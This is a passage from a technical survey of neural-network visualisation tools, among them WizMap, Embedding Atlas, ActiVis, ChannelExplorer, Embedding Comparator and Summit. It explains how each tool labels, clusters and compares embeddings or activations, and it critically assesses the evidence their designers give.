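where *K<sub>b</sub>* is a bell-shaped curve of width *b*. The program computes this at 200 × 200 places and joins those with equal density. A standard formula, Silverman's rule, sets the width. It makes the bumps narrower when there are more points, but slowly: in two dimensions, 64 times as many points only halve the width. A small group that is narrower than the bump spreads out into a low rise, which may not reach the lowest contour line.

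WizMap generates the keywords using a quadtree, which divides the map into four equal squares, each of those into four, and so on down to small tiles. It summarises the smallest tiles first, then merges them into progressively larger squares and summarises those, until one square covers the whole map. As the user zooms, WizMap switches to summaries of a suitable level. It automatically places some labels near the centres of dense areas, and shows the summary of the nearest tile wherever the user points.

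To choose the words, the program treats all the texts in a tile as one long document and scores each word by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the usual form, the score of word *w* in tile *T* is

$$\text{score}(w, T) = \text{count}(w, T) \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where *N* is the number of tiles at that level and *N<sub>w</sub>* is the number of tiles that contain the word. Suppose there are 64 tiles of research abstracts. In one tile, "model" appears 600 times, but it also appears in every other tile, so it scores 600 × ln 1 = 0. "Translation" appears 200 times and occurs in 8 tiles, which gives 200 × ln 8 ≈ 416. "Sarcasm" appears 30 times and nowhere else, which gives 30 × ln 64 ≈ 125. The tile's first keyword is "translation". If the label has room for several words, the papers on sarcasm may still get a mention, but if it has room for only one they vanish,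 much as the printed text vanished from the fur cell. Zooming in may bring them back.

The method is fast because the program counts words only once and combines the counts as it merges tiles. Summarising 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a MacBook Pro. For images and other data without text, the summary is the item closest to the tile's average, which gives a good impression of the typical item but almost never shows an unusual one.

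Tile boundaries don't depend on the data, so a topic at the corner of four tiles splits into four parts, and each may be too small to get a keyword in its tile. Wang and colleagues say the summaries are sensitive to tile size and suggest that future tools could use clusters instead.

The WizMap paper demonstrates the tool with scenarios about invented users. In one, a historian of science maps 63,000 abstracts on language processing, finds a cluster about translation at the top right, then searches for "dialogue" and sees that the matching papers lie together. Search is useful for checking the labels because it finds a word wherever it occurs, including in tiles where it isn't a keyword.

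### Labels from a density map

Embedding Atlas, Apple's viewer, labels clusters instead of fixed tiles. Ren and colleagues find the clusters in a density map, usually of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. From each pixel, the program moves to the neighbouring pixel with the highest density, and repeats this until it reaches a peak. All pixels that lead to the same peak form one cluster. For example, in a single row of pixels with densities 1, 5, 9, 6, 2, 0.5, 3, 8 and 4, the first five lead to the peak of 9 and the other four to the peak of 8.

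Next, the program merges a cluster into its neighbour if the cluster's peak lies very close to their shared boundary, since such a peak hardly stands out. It then removes every pixel with a density below a tenth of its cluster's peak. If the two clusters in the row stay separate, the cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.8, so it removes only the pixel with a density of 0.5. Finally, it covers each cluster with rectangles, retrieves the texts inside them from a database, and picks keywords using a variant of TF-IDF with clusters instead of tiles.

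Clustering time depends on the number of pixels, so adding points hardly increases it. Finding the clusters took 55 milliseconds for both 63,000 and 1.28 million points, plus about 40 milliseconds or less to compute the density map. Supercluster, a fast program that works on the points themselves, took 269 milliseconds for the smaller set and 5.6 seconds for the larger one. Labelling is much slower, taking around 36 seconds for 250 clusters in a dataset of 200,000 texts. There is less evidence on quality than on speed, because Ren and colleagues show the clusters from both programs side by side and describe them as similar without measuring how good either set is.

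They deliberately clustered the points by their positions on the flat map, so that the clusters match the groups people see. Clusters from the original space could overlap on the screen and confuse people. But they accept that the map's clusters do not faithfully represent the original data. If UMAP has split one group in two, the program will label each half separately. Some word always scores highest, so both halves will get plausible labels even if they barely differ, and the labels will make the false gap more convincing.

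The merging step may also leave a small group unlabelled by absorbing it into a large cluster beside it. According to Apple's *EmbeddingViewMosaic* documentation, the viewer filters out clusters before labelling if their density is below a threshold set relative to the densest part of the map, and it draws contours only above a minimum density. Developers can change both thresholds. With either in use, a blank area of the map may still contain items, including the rare ones an analyst most wants to find.

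### Filtering and drawing in the browser

Embedding Atlas also displays each item's other information. Ren and colleagues use the example of 196,630 wine reviews, each with a country, a price and a score. The program converts the review texts into vectors, projects them with UMAP, and shows the map next to charts of the other columns. The views are coordinated, so when the user selects the United States, France and Italy in the country chart, the map highlights the 140,732 matching reviews and the other charts update to cover only those.

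The viewer filters its charts using DuckDB, a database that can run inside the browser, and Mosaic, a system that coordinates the displays. Each selection becomes a condition, such as "country is France", and DuckDB recomputes the other charts under that condition. For larger datasets, the viewer can use a copy of DuckDB on a server, which has more memory. Filtering helps users find a rare group that averages or labels hide, but only if one of the columns identifies it. For example, filtering by country or price won't pick out the reviews that mention an unusual flaw.

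To draw the dots, the graphics processor turns each row of data into a small square, trims it to a circle, and blends the colours using a method that does not depend on drawing order, so overlapping red and blue dots look the same whichever is drawn first. It also computes the density map in real time. Another page of Apple's documentation, *EmbeddingView*, describes one mode that draws every point individually and another that shows density contours when the user zooms out.

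In the wine example, a hypothetical analyst colours the map by country, sees clusters, and hypothesizes that wines from the same region taste alike. But the vectors come from the wording of reviews, so reviews of wines from one region could also cluster because they mention the same grapes or places. Better filtering would not show which explanation is right.

### What the frame rate measures

Ren and colleagues tested how fast Embedding Atlas draws synthetic data on an Apple M1 Pro computer with a 10-core processor, a 16-core graphics processor and 32 GB of memory. In a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, it drew up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second, and 10 million or more at 25. In density mode with 5 million points, enlarging the view to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels reduced the rate from 46 to 33 frames per second. They report no frame rates for other tools on the same computer. They compared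 its features with those of five other tools, but two of its designers made the ratings, using a list of features drawn up for Embedding Atlas.

The results describe the tool as it was in 2025. The *embedding-atlas* page on piwheels, a repository of Python packages, dates the first two listed versions, 0.7.0 and 0.7.1, to 9 May of that year. Version 0.8.0 added the ability to compute embeddings and projections within the tool, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of embedding-atlas*. By May 2026, the package page for Apple's *Embedding Atlas* listed version 0.20.0. According to the page, users can supply a list of each item's nearest neighbours, which the viewer then shows for any selected point, much as the Embedding Projector does. Apple's documentation still recommends the map component for "up to a few millions of points", fewer than the benchmark's 10 million.

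The program redraws the view in about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames per second and in 40 milliseconds at 25. Panning and zooming look smooth at the higher rate, and people may explore more when the display keeps up with them. The frame rate excludes the time spent computing the vectors and the projection before drawing starts. It also excludes the time the database takes to answer after a selection, so it can't show whether filtering meets Shneiderman's target of a tenth of a second.

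Drawing speed also does not show whether a label fits its cluster or whether users notice a small group. The WizMap and Embedding Atlas teams did not run user studies. Synthetic data would work as well for a user study as it does for a speed test. A researcher could hide 200 items of a known kind among a million others and record how many users find them, how long they take, and how many report groups that do not exist.

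## Comparing groups of inputs, layers and models

A map of a whole collection gives an overview, but many questions about a network are narrower. A developer may want to know why a classifier confuses two kinds of question, at which layer a network starts to distinguish cats from sharks, or what further training has changed. To answer such questions, the user varies the inputs, the layer or the model and holds the other two fixed. Comparison also makes activations easier to interpret. The 100 numbers that a layer of 100 neurons outputs for one sentence mean little alone, but if one neuron's output is high for every question about places and low for all other questions, the user has a first idea of what that neuron responds to.

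### Groups of inputs

ActiVis, the tool for large industrial models, compares how one layer of a model responds to different inputs. *ActiVis* demonstrates the tool on a classifier that sorts a collection of 5,500 questions into six categories, such as location, number and description. The user picks a layer from a diagram of the network, and the program draws a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each input or group of inputs. Darker circles in the table mean stronger activations. Users can define a group by its category, by the model's prediction, by a word in the text or by a condition such as "age over 20".

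The row for a group shows the average activations of its members. Let *A* be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Let *S* have a row for each input and a column for each group, with a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The program computes

$$S^{\top}A$$

and divides each row of the result by the size of the group. If two questions contain "where" and produce the activations (4, 0) and (2, 2), their sum is (6, 2) and the group's row shows (3, 1). The computing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and in practice it is about as long as testing the model takes.

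Users can sort the columns by their average for one category and then look for individual questions with the same pattern. The table is linked to a t-SNE projection, so pointing at a group's row highlights its members in the projection, and clicking a dot there adds that input to the table. Another panel shows a sample of about 1,000 inputs, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right.

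Averages hide the variation within a group, as they do in the cells of the activation atlas. Two groups can also have clearly different averages even when many of their members overlap. In the designers' example, the rows for the six categories look distinct, but the projection does not clearly separate the questions. During development, one researcher asked for more detail than averages, and the designers tried adding each neuron's variance and distribution. Other researchers warned that these summaries could also mislead, because they might miss patterns involving many neurons at once. The designers therefore added the t-SNE view, which has the distortions described earlier.

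One of their usage scenarios shows how easily a user can over-interpret a row. An invented user notices that the model labels many number questions as descriptions, and that these often begin with "What is", such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?". She groups all the "What is" questions, sees no clear pattern in the group's row, and suspects that the model has not learned to distinguish their intents. She may be right, but the row is weak evidence because the group contains several categories, and its average could look blurred even if the model classified every question correctly. She would learn more by splitting the questions by their true category and comparing those rows.

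The designers of ActiVis developed it over twelve months with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. The first version displayed the activations of only one input at a time, so users could not compare inputs. The second showed every layer at once, which overwhelmed users. The designers then deployed the tool on FBLearner Flow, the company's internal system for training models. A developer had to add three function calls to a model's code and list which layers to record, because recording all of them would take too much time and storage. When training finished, the system gave the user a link to ActiVis. The deployment is good evidence that the tool could fit into a company's routine and handle large datasets, including one with 5 million training examples. The designers do not report how many people later used it.

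For the case studies, three Facebook employees each spent an hour with the designers, answering questions about their work and exploring their own text classifiers. A data scientist found that some texts with very different content produced unexpectedly similar activations, and that some neurons did not activate at all. She suspected that other training settings would improve the model and decided to change them. An engineer found that some words barely activated a layer he had expected them to activate strongly. These findings are insights in the sense used here because someone could check them. The designers do not report whether the data scientist's next model was better, and they left the tool's effect on training to a later, longer study. Another scenario, with an invented user, illustrates how noticing inactive neurons and trying other settings could improve a ranking model.

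### Passages with similar hidden states

ActiVis users must define a group before comparing it with anything. The tool in *LSTMVis* (2016) instead starts from one example and finds similar ones. It was designed for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector called the hidden state at each step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common type of recurrent network.

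The user selects a stretch of the input, such as a phrase, as a guess about what the hidden state keeps track of. The program searches a large dataset for passages, which can vary in length, where the hidden state behaves similarly. It lines up the results with annotations from the user's field, such as grammatical labels, so the user can see what the passages have in common. The designers demonstrate this on data with nested structure, phrases in text and chord progressions in music.

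Suppose a user selects some words inside brackets, and 45 of the 50 passages that the program retrieves are also inside brackets. The pattern may track brackets, but if 90% of the dataset is inside brackets, 50 passages picked at random would give about the same result. The search also starts from the pattern, so it can't find bracketed passages that lack it. To find those, the user would have to collect bracketed passages first and count how many show the pattern. *LSTMVis* presents its tool as a way to isolate patterns for further statistical analysis, which could include both checks.

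### Layers and channels

A user can also keep a set of images fixed while moving from layer to layer. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes such a tool for networks with image-like layers. The tool is meant to show how distinct a network's representations of different classes are, a property called class separability. The paper's main example is InceptionV3, a later relative of the network in the activation atlas.

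The program first reduces each channel's response to an image to a single number. By default, it ignores minus signs, chooses a threshold automatically and adds up the values above it. For a channel with the values −6, 1, 0 and 5 and a threshold of 2, the summary is 6 + 5 = 11. Ignoring the signs prevents large positive and negative values from cancelling each other out. But the program calculates this summary before the step in which many networks turn negative values into zeros, so a channel can look active when it passes nothing on. In a 2026 version of the paper, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues report that about 19% of InceptionV3's channels contain negative values. They compared summaries from before and after the zeroing step and saw no qualitative difference in the displays.

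Each layer has three main views. The first is a scatterplot in which each point is an image, placed by projecting its channel summaries. The default projection was UMAP in 2025 and is t-SNE in the 2026 version, partly because t-SNE is the most common choice in similar systems. To compensate for the projection's distortion, the program finds clusters among the unprojected summaries and draws an outline around each one. An image that appears far from the rest of its class may still be in the same cluster.

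The second view is a matrix that compares every pair of images. For each image, the program selects the channels with the highest summaries. It then measures the overlap between two images by dividing the number of channels in both top sets by the number in at least one. A high overlap between images of two classes suggests that the layer does not separate those classes well, and a low overlap within a class suggests that its images have little in common at that layer.

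The third view is a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image, grouped by class. A channel that responds to all the tiger sharks and to little else appears as a dark stripe across the tiger shark columns. To bring such channels to the top, the program gives channel *i* the score

$$\zeta_i = \sum_{u<v} \lVert c_{ui} - c_{vi} \rVert,$$

where *c<sub>ui</sub>* is the list of the channel's summaries for the images of class *u*. Suppose there are two images per class, and a channel's summaries are (9, 9) for sharks, (1, 1) for cats and (1, 1) for dogs. The distance from sharks to cats is √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3, the distance from sharks to dogs is the same, and the distance from cats to dogs is 0, which gives a score of about 22.6. A channel with a summary of 5 for every image scores 0 and goes to the bottom.

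Taken literally, this formula compares the first shark with the first cat and the second shark with the second cat, so the order of the images matters. If a channel's summaries are (9, 1) for both sharks and cats, the distance is 0. Listing the cats in reverse order raises it to 11.3, although the channel separates the classes no better. Scaling up all of a channel's values also raises the score. Dividing the difference between the class averages by the spread within the classes would avoid both problems.

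The tool's most convincing use was finding mislabelled photographs, a result anyone can check by looking at them. Among 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a separate cluster of tigers appeared in the late layers. The evidence on channels is harder to interpret. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed up to 74% of the channels in one late layer, and the network's average precision on 50,000 test images fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. But two standard automatic methods for shrinking a network, which they applied to a different model, preserved precision about equally well. They see their approach's advantage as letting people choose which classes to protect.

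In the evaluation, nine graduate students each spent an hour using the tool on 25 images from five classes, while one of its designers led the session. All nine agreed that the great white shark and the tiger shark were the most easily confused pair. Five thought the Persian cat class varied most within itself, and four chose the great white shark. The students also traced a confusing image back through the network to find the layer where the confusion became less noticeable, and their answers were split among mixed6, mixed7, mixed9 and mixed10.

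Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues interpret what appear to be the same sessions differently in the two versions of their paper. In 2025, they wrote that the choices of layer varied widely and that the tool can't pinpoint a faulty layer or channel. In 2026, they presented the same range of layers as evidence that participants can consistently find the layers where separability is low. The earlier interpretation seems better supported, because a developer choosing which layer to retrain would still have four candidates.

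The last task was also too easy. Participants picked channels from the bottom half of the heatmap that seemed to respond to the wrong things, and removing them didn't change the model's performance. But the designers could remove most of a layer's lowest-ranked channels without much effect, so a random selection from the bottom half would probably have passed too.

### Two embeddings of the same items

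Comparing two models is harder because the numbers in their vectors have no common meaning. The third number in one model's vector for "bank" doesn't correspond to the third number in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. One solution is to align the models by fitting a rotation or another linear map from one space to the other, but this works poorly if the spaces have different structures. *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2019) avoids alignment by comparing each item's neighbours in the two models.

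They first interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings in machine learning, computational biology and the digital humanities. Most compared two embeddings by choosing some words or other items and looking up their nearest neighbours in each. Many worried that this was unprincipled, since they could miss unexpected changes or seem to be cherry-picking. Several also distrusted alignment and t-SNE. One had stopped using t-SNE and said, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE."

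The Embedding Comparator therefore scores every item. If *N*₁(*w*) and *N*₂(*w*) are the sets of the *k* nearest neighbours of item *w* in the two embeddings, its score is

$$\text{LNS}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w) \cup N_2(w)|}.$$

LNS stands for local neighbourhood similarity, and the ratio is the same one that ChannelExplorer uses for channels. Suppose *k* is 5, and the neighbours of "mean" are as follows:

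- **Older books:** *imply*, *convey*, *intend*, *signify*, *express*
- **Newer books:** *imply*, *convey*, *average*, *median*, *variance*

The lists share two words and contain 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 different words in total, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. This is lower than the share of each list that survives, 2/5. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The score ignores distances and the order of the neighbours, so a word that keeps the same neighbours gets 1 even if it moves much further away from them. A low score for "mean" also doesn't show whether the word moved or its old neighbours moved away from it.

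The program displays the scores in a histogram and lists the items in two columns, one starting with the items that changed most and the other with those that changed least. For each item, it draws two small scatterplots side by side, showing the item's neighbours in each embedding. Colours distinguish neighbours shared by both embeddings from those found in only one, and the program also lists the two kinds separately. Boggust and colleagues call each item's display a domino. Users can filter the dominoes by selecting part of the histogram or by searching for a word.

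In one case study, a researcher compared word embeddings before and after training them further to classify film reviews. "Bore" had moved from words like "carrying" to words like "dull", and "7" had moved closer to positive adjectives, as one might expect from reviews that give marks out of ten. More surprisingly, "generous" had become more negative. The researcher searched the training reviews and found phrases such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". This check uses evidence from outside the display, unlike a match between two linked views.

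Boggust and colleagues then asked 15 people with experience of embeddings to compare word vectors from books of 1800–1810 with vectors from books of 1990–2000. Each participant spent half the session with the Embedding Comparator and half in a Jupyter notebook, a document for writing and running code. The notebook included code for making projections and listing neighbours. Seven participants started with the Comparator and eight with the notebook.

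| Average per participant | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Number of insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Number of theories about causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |

All three differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But Boggust and colleagues counted an insight whenever a participant pointed out a meaningful similarity or difference, and they do not describe checking whether it was correct. People can produce such statements quickly by reading down a list of the most changed words. The results therefore show that people make more observations with the tool, and make them sooner, but not that they understand the embeddings better.

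They also don't show which part of the tool helped. In the notebook, nine participants thought of words that might have changed and looked them up one by one, and three wrote no code of their own. One participant wrote a similar overlap score, but the code was too slow for more than about 40 words. A fairer comparison would add a ready-made list of scores to the notebook. If the difference then disappeared, the benefit would come from the ranking, not the dominoes or the interactive display.

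### When comparisons mislead

Viewers can misread two side-by-side projections by comparing their coordinates directly. The Embedding Comparator uses PCA by default, and PCA can flip an axis without any change in the data. After the extra training on film reviews, positive words were on the left of the projection and negative words on the right. Their separation within that plot may be meaningful, but which group is on the left is not, and neither is a shift from right to left between the two plots.

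Comparing t-SNE plots of different layers is also problematic. *ActiVis* shows three successive layers whose projections look increasingly clustered, and presents this as a sign that the network gradually organises the data. That may well be true, but silhouette scores computed from each layer's original activations would be better evidence than t-SNE plots.

The size of the neighbourhood can affect which items seem to have changed. The Embedding Comparator uses 50 neighbours by default, and users can adjust this with a slider. When Boggust and colleagues reduced the number for two sets of English books, "les" became one of the most stable words, because its closest neighbours in both sets were the same few French words. A word that keeps all of its 5 nearest neighbours but only 10 of its 50 nearest scores 1 with the smaller neighbourhood and 10/90, or about 0.11, with the larger one. Both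 scores are correct, but the first covers only the word's closest neighbours.

Scores from different neighbourhood sizes are not comparable, because larger neighbourhoods overlap more by chance. In the comparison of historical books, which covers 6,121 words, two unrelated embeddings would score below 0.01 on average with 50 neighbours, but about 0.32 with 3,000. The comparison includes only words that were frequent in all five of the decades that Boggust and colleagues selected, so it omits any word that became common late in the period, however much its use changed.

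Even at a fixed size, a low score may come from the training process. Several participants suggested that rare words have less stable vectors. If so, two embeddings trained on the same books from different random starting points would also differ on rare words, and this instability would put some words at the top of the "most changed" list. A user could first compare two such embeddings, then trust only changes that are clearly larger than the differences between them.

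A table of 100 neurons and 50 groups has 5,000 cells that could stand out by chance, and groups that a user defines after looking at the data add to this problem of multiple comparisons. Small groups are especially likely to stand out because averages of few inputs vary more. If the inputs vary independently, the average of 4 inputs varies ten times as much as the average of 400. In one ActiVis scenario, the user takes a neuron's strong response to a single group as a sign that the neuron may be useful for prediction, but chance can produce the same pattern in a large table.

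The program can also choose which images to show. The 2026 version of ChannelExplorer clusters the images of a class by their activations and shows one image from each cluster. This sample is varied, but it makes rare and common kinds of image look equally frequent, and gaps between the points may exist partly because the program left out the images in between. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues used samples like this to argue that "ox" contains two subclasses, musk oxen and bulls. They then ran the model on the whole dataset, checked the new subclasses by hand and retrained the last layer with the extra classes, without losing accuracy. The photographs confirm that the label covers two kinds of animal, but measuring how sharply the network separates them would require all the images of the class or a random sample.

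## Graphs that summarise a whole image class

Summit, a browser tool for InceptionV1, draws an attribution graph for one class of images at a time. Each node is a channel that images of the class often activate strongly, and each edge links a channel to one in a later layer that it often contributes to strongly. A heatmap of channels can show which ones respond to sharks, but not which earlier channels they depend on. Hohman and colleagues computed a graph for each of the 1,000 classes in the training set of 1.2 million images, so a typical graph summarises about 1,200 images.

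### How Summit builds a graph

The calculation covers nine layers of InceptionV1, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. For each image, the program finds the highest activation that each channel reaches at any position. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is this maximum for channel *j*, the channel's share of the layer's total is

$$p_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k z_k}.$$

For each image in the class, the program sorts the channels by share and marks the top ones, up to a combined share of 3%. It then counts the images in which it marked each channel. A channel with a count of 900 was among the most active in 900 images.

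The number of marked channels varies from image to image. With four channels and a threshold of 85%, for example, maxima of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give shares of about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The first two add up to 80% and the third would bring the total to 93%, so the program marks two channels. Maxima of 5, 4, 3 and 3 give shares of about 33%, 27%, 20% and 20%. The first three add up to 80%, so the program marks three. A rule that always marked two channels would have dropped the third, although it is nearly as active as the second.

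These results follow the paper's formula, which keeps the total at or below the threshold. In the paper's description in words, the program stops only when the total exceeds the threshold, which would add one more channel in both examples. The difference could matter at a 3% threshold, because the formula would mark no channels in an image whose strongest channel had a share of 4%.

The next step measures how much each channel influences those in the following layer. Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be the grid of activations for channel *i*, and let *K<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(j)</sup> be the slice of filter *j* that applies to it. The network computes channel *j* of the next layer by sliding each slice over its grid, an operation called convolution (written ∗), and adding up the results:

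$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}.$$

Each term in the sum is a grid showing how much channel *i* adds to channel *j* at each position. The program takes the highest value in this grid as the influence of *i* on *j* for that image. It records the five most influential inputs to each channel and counts how often each connection appears across the class. Hohman and colleagues chose a fixed number of inputs because the influences were less concentrated in a few channels than the activations were. Some connections in InceptionV1 pass through an extra layer between two of the nine, and for these the program uses the smaller of the two steps' counts.

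This gives a graph with a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to read. To select the most important nodes, the program uses personalised PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. It imagines a walker who moves from node to node, takes edges with high counts more often, and occasionally jumps to a node with a high activation count. In the usual form, the scores *r* satisfy

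$$r = \alpha P r + (1 - \alpha)\,q,$$

where *P* holds the probabilities of moving along each edge, *q* holds the probabilities of jumping to each node, and *α* is the chance of following an edge instead of jumping. A channel gets a high score if it is often active or if it connects to other channels with high scores. The program runs 100 iterations, then keeps the top channels in each layer until they make up 7.5% of that layer's total score. In mixed4c, this leaves fewer than 40 of the 512 channels.

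Generating the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a workstation with eight graphics processors, 80 processor cores and 504 GB of memory. A single class takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, including about 30 seconds for PageRank. Users don't need this hardware because their browsers load precomputed graphs.

### Summit's three linked views

The Embedding View maps every class as a dot, which UMAP places according to the class's activation counts at one layer. The user can zoom in until the names appear, and click a dot to load that class in the other views. A small diagram of the network appears above the map, and clicking another layer in it moves the dots to their positions for that layer. The layout for each layer starts from the previous one, so users can follow a class as it moves.

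The Class Sidebar lists the classes in order of similarity to the selected one. The program measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two classes' vectors of counts. Each entry shows the network's accuracy on the class and a small histogram of the probabilities it assigned to the class's images. Pointing at an entry highlights its dot on the map, and scrolling highlights the dots of all the entries in view. Users can search for a class, or sort by accuracy to find the classes the network handles worst. The list is a more reliable guide to similarity than the map because UMAP does not affect it.

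The largest view shows the graph, with one row per layer, from mixed3a at the bottom to mixed5b at the top. Each node is a feature visualisation of its channel. Larger pictures mean higher activation counts, and thicker lines mean higher influence counts. When the user points at a channel, the program highlights its connections and shows the ten image patches from the whole dataset that activate it most strongly. Moving the pointer across the picture shows four other visualisations of the same channel, which can reveal what else it responds to. One slider removes the channels with the lowest counts, and two others adjust the graph's width and height.

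Hohman and colleagues also draw conclusions from the number of channels in a row. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large channels and "drum" has many small ones. They interpret this as a sign that the network has to combine more detectors to represent a drum. But photographs of drums may vary more, so different channels are active in different photographs. The graph would look the same either way, because it contains only totals for the class.

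### Fish, carts and bears

Hohman and colleagues demonstrated Summit with scenarios from their own exploration and did not run a user study. Their best-known example is the class "tench", a kind of fish. The early layers of its graph have no channels for fish or water, but many that seem to detect fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales first appear in the layer mixed4d, and even these respond to the body of the fish, not its eyes, face or fins. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They concluded that the network represents tench by combining detectors for people, scales and brown fish bodies.

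They then looked for a fish that people don't usually hold and chose the lionfish, which has venomous spines. As they expected, its graph has no channels for people. It also has few channels for parts of fish. Most respond to textures such as stripes and quills, and these channels feed into a late channel for orange fish in water.

"Horsecart" stood out because its dot moved a long way between layers on the map. In the early layers, its nearest neighbours are machines such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers they are bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the last layer they are machines again. The graph contains channels for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and horses with saddles. A jump on the map could be an artefact of the UMAP layout, so the changing list of neighbours is better evidence that the class really shifts.

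The researchers compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears, which share many channels in mixed4c and then diverge into separate channels for black and brown fur and faces. The researchers suggest that the network tells the bears apart by colour, as people might. The graphs support this only weakly, because photographs of black bears will activate channels for black fur whether or not the network uses colour to decide. Someone could test the idea by tinting the fur brown in photographs of black bears and checking whether the predictions change.

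Hohman and colleagues also found five channels that were highly active in every class and did not seem to respond to anything meaningful. These were channels 67 and 190 in mixed3a and channels 390, 399 and 412 in mixed3b. Channel 67, for example, responds to the frame of the image. The researchers excluded all five channels and recomputed every graph.

Excluding the five channels made the graphs easier to interpret, but it fixed only the most extreme cases of a problem that affects other channels too. A channel can get a high count for a class because it is active in most images, whatever their class. If a channel for people is among the most active in 600 of 1,200 tench photographs, a user also needs to know how often it is among the most active in other classes. A count of 600 would be remarkable if the channel's average across classes were 50, but not if it were 590.

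### Does the prediction depend on the hands?

The researchers inspected the photographs and confirmed that many pictures of tench contain hands. Channels for hands are therefore likely to be active in these images, but the network could detect hands and still ignore them when it classifies the fish as a tench. The comparison with lionfish doesn't show whether the network uses hands either. Only the tench photographs contain people, so channels for people would appear in the tench graph and not in the lionfish graph even if the network ignored hands.

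The graph can't answer the question because it stops at mixed5b, one step before the class scores. The network computes those scores from the layer's activations, using a separate weight for each channel and class, and Summit does not use these weights. The graph would look the same even if the weights for "tench" cancelled out the hand channels' contribution.

It is also somewhat unclear what the "hand" channels respond to in these tench photographs. The user sees the ten patches from the whole dataset that activate each channel most strongly. A channel that responds most to fingers might also respond, less strongly, to the smooth side of a fish. To test this, the researchers could have checked where in the photographs each channel was active.

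Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, examined one consequence of the claim. If a classifier relies on people to recognise tench, it should do worse when there are no people. They collected new photographs from Google Images and measured a classifier's accuracy in three settings:

- **Held by a person:** 40 of 40 correct
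- **In a net:** 39 of 40 correct
- **Underwater:** 35 of 40 correct

They concluded that "tench without people" was too broad a description of the weakness, and that the drop came from underwater scenes. The samples are small, and if five errors had fallen at random among the 80 photographs of held and underwater tench, all five would have landed in the same group about one time in 18. But the classifier was right about most of the underwater photographs, so it could recognise a tench without a person in the picture.

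*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) and *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) altered photographs to make classifiers label them "tench". The altered pictures in both papers include added human hands and faces. These results suggest that some classifiers have learned to associate people with tench. They are compatible with the findings of Plumb and colleagues, because hands can raise the score for "tench" without being necessary for it. Neither result establishes how InceptionV1 uses its hand channels.

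*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a more direct test of whether a misleading cue alone is enough to produce a label. Its dataset, Spurious ImageNet, consists of real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. For "hummingbird", these are photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird, which classifiers consistently label "hummingbird". The equivalent for tench would be photographs of anglers with empty hands. Unlike altered images, real photographs have no editing artefacts that could mislead a classifier.

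To find out whether particular channels matter, a researcher has to change their activations, for example by replacing each one with its average, a form of ablation. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) did this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* for class graphs of vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The nodes in their graphs are hidden units of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of several layers from a few active units. An edge's weight combines the strength of the connection between two units with how often they are active together. For 50 randomly chosen classes, the researchers ablated the ten earlier units with the highest weights and measured the network's accuracy.

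| Network | No ablation | Random units | Top ten by joint activity alone | Top ten by edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Random units are a weak comparison, since many of them may hardly be active in the images. The fourth column gives a more informative one. Units chosen by how often they are active together, a method closer to Summit's activation counts, were less important than units chosen by also taking the connections into account. The results show that these graphs include units the networks rely on, at least as a group, but not that every unit in a graph matters, because the test removed ten at once. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

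They also use the graphs to search for misleading cues automatically, by looking for units with strong connections to the class that are rarely active in its images. This search finds bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". But if a misleading cue appears in most photographs of a class, as hands do with tench, the search would classify it as a genuine cause. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues combined images from three datasets, which helps only if the other two have different biases.

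### What the counts and maxima leave out

Summit counts each image at most once per channel, so a few photographs with extreme activations can't dominate the graph. But a channel just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it, and a channel just below it isn't counted.

Combining data from all the images before connecting the channels can also create paths that don't occur in any single image. Suppose channel A strongly influences B in 600 photographs, and B strongly influences C in the other 600. The graph would show a path from A to B to C, although no photograph contained both steps. The program would also draw a direct edge from A to C, with a count of 600, if B were in one of InceptionV1's extra layers. The path from "person" to "hands holding fish" to the tench prediction could also combine steps from different photographs.

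Taking each channel's maximum keeps small details that an average would dilute. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives an example from another kind of class graph, in which a low-level concept for red is important for recognising a house finch even though most of the picture is grey. However, a maximum does not distinguish a texture that covers the whole image from one that activates the channel at a single position, perhaps by accident.

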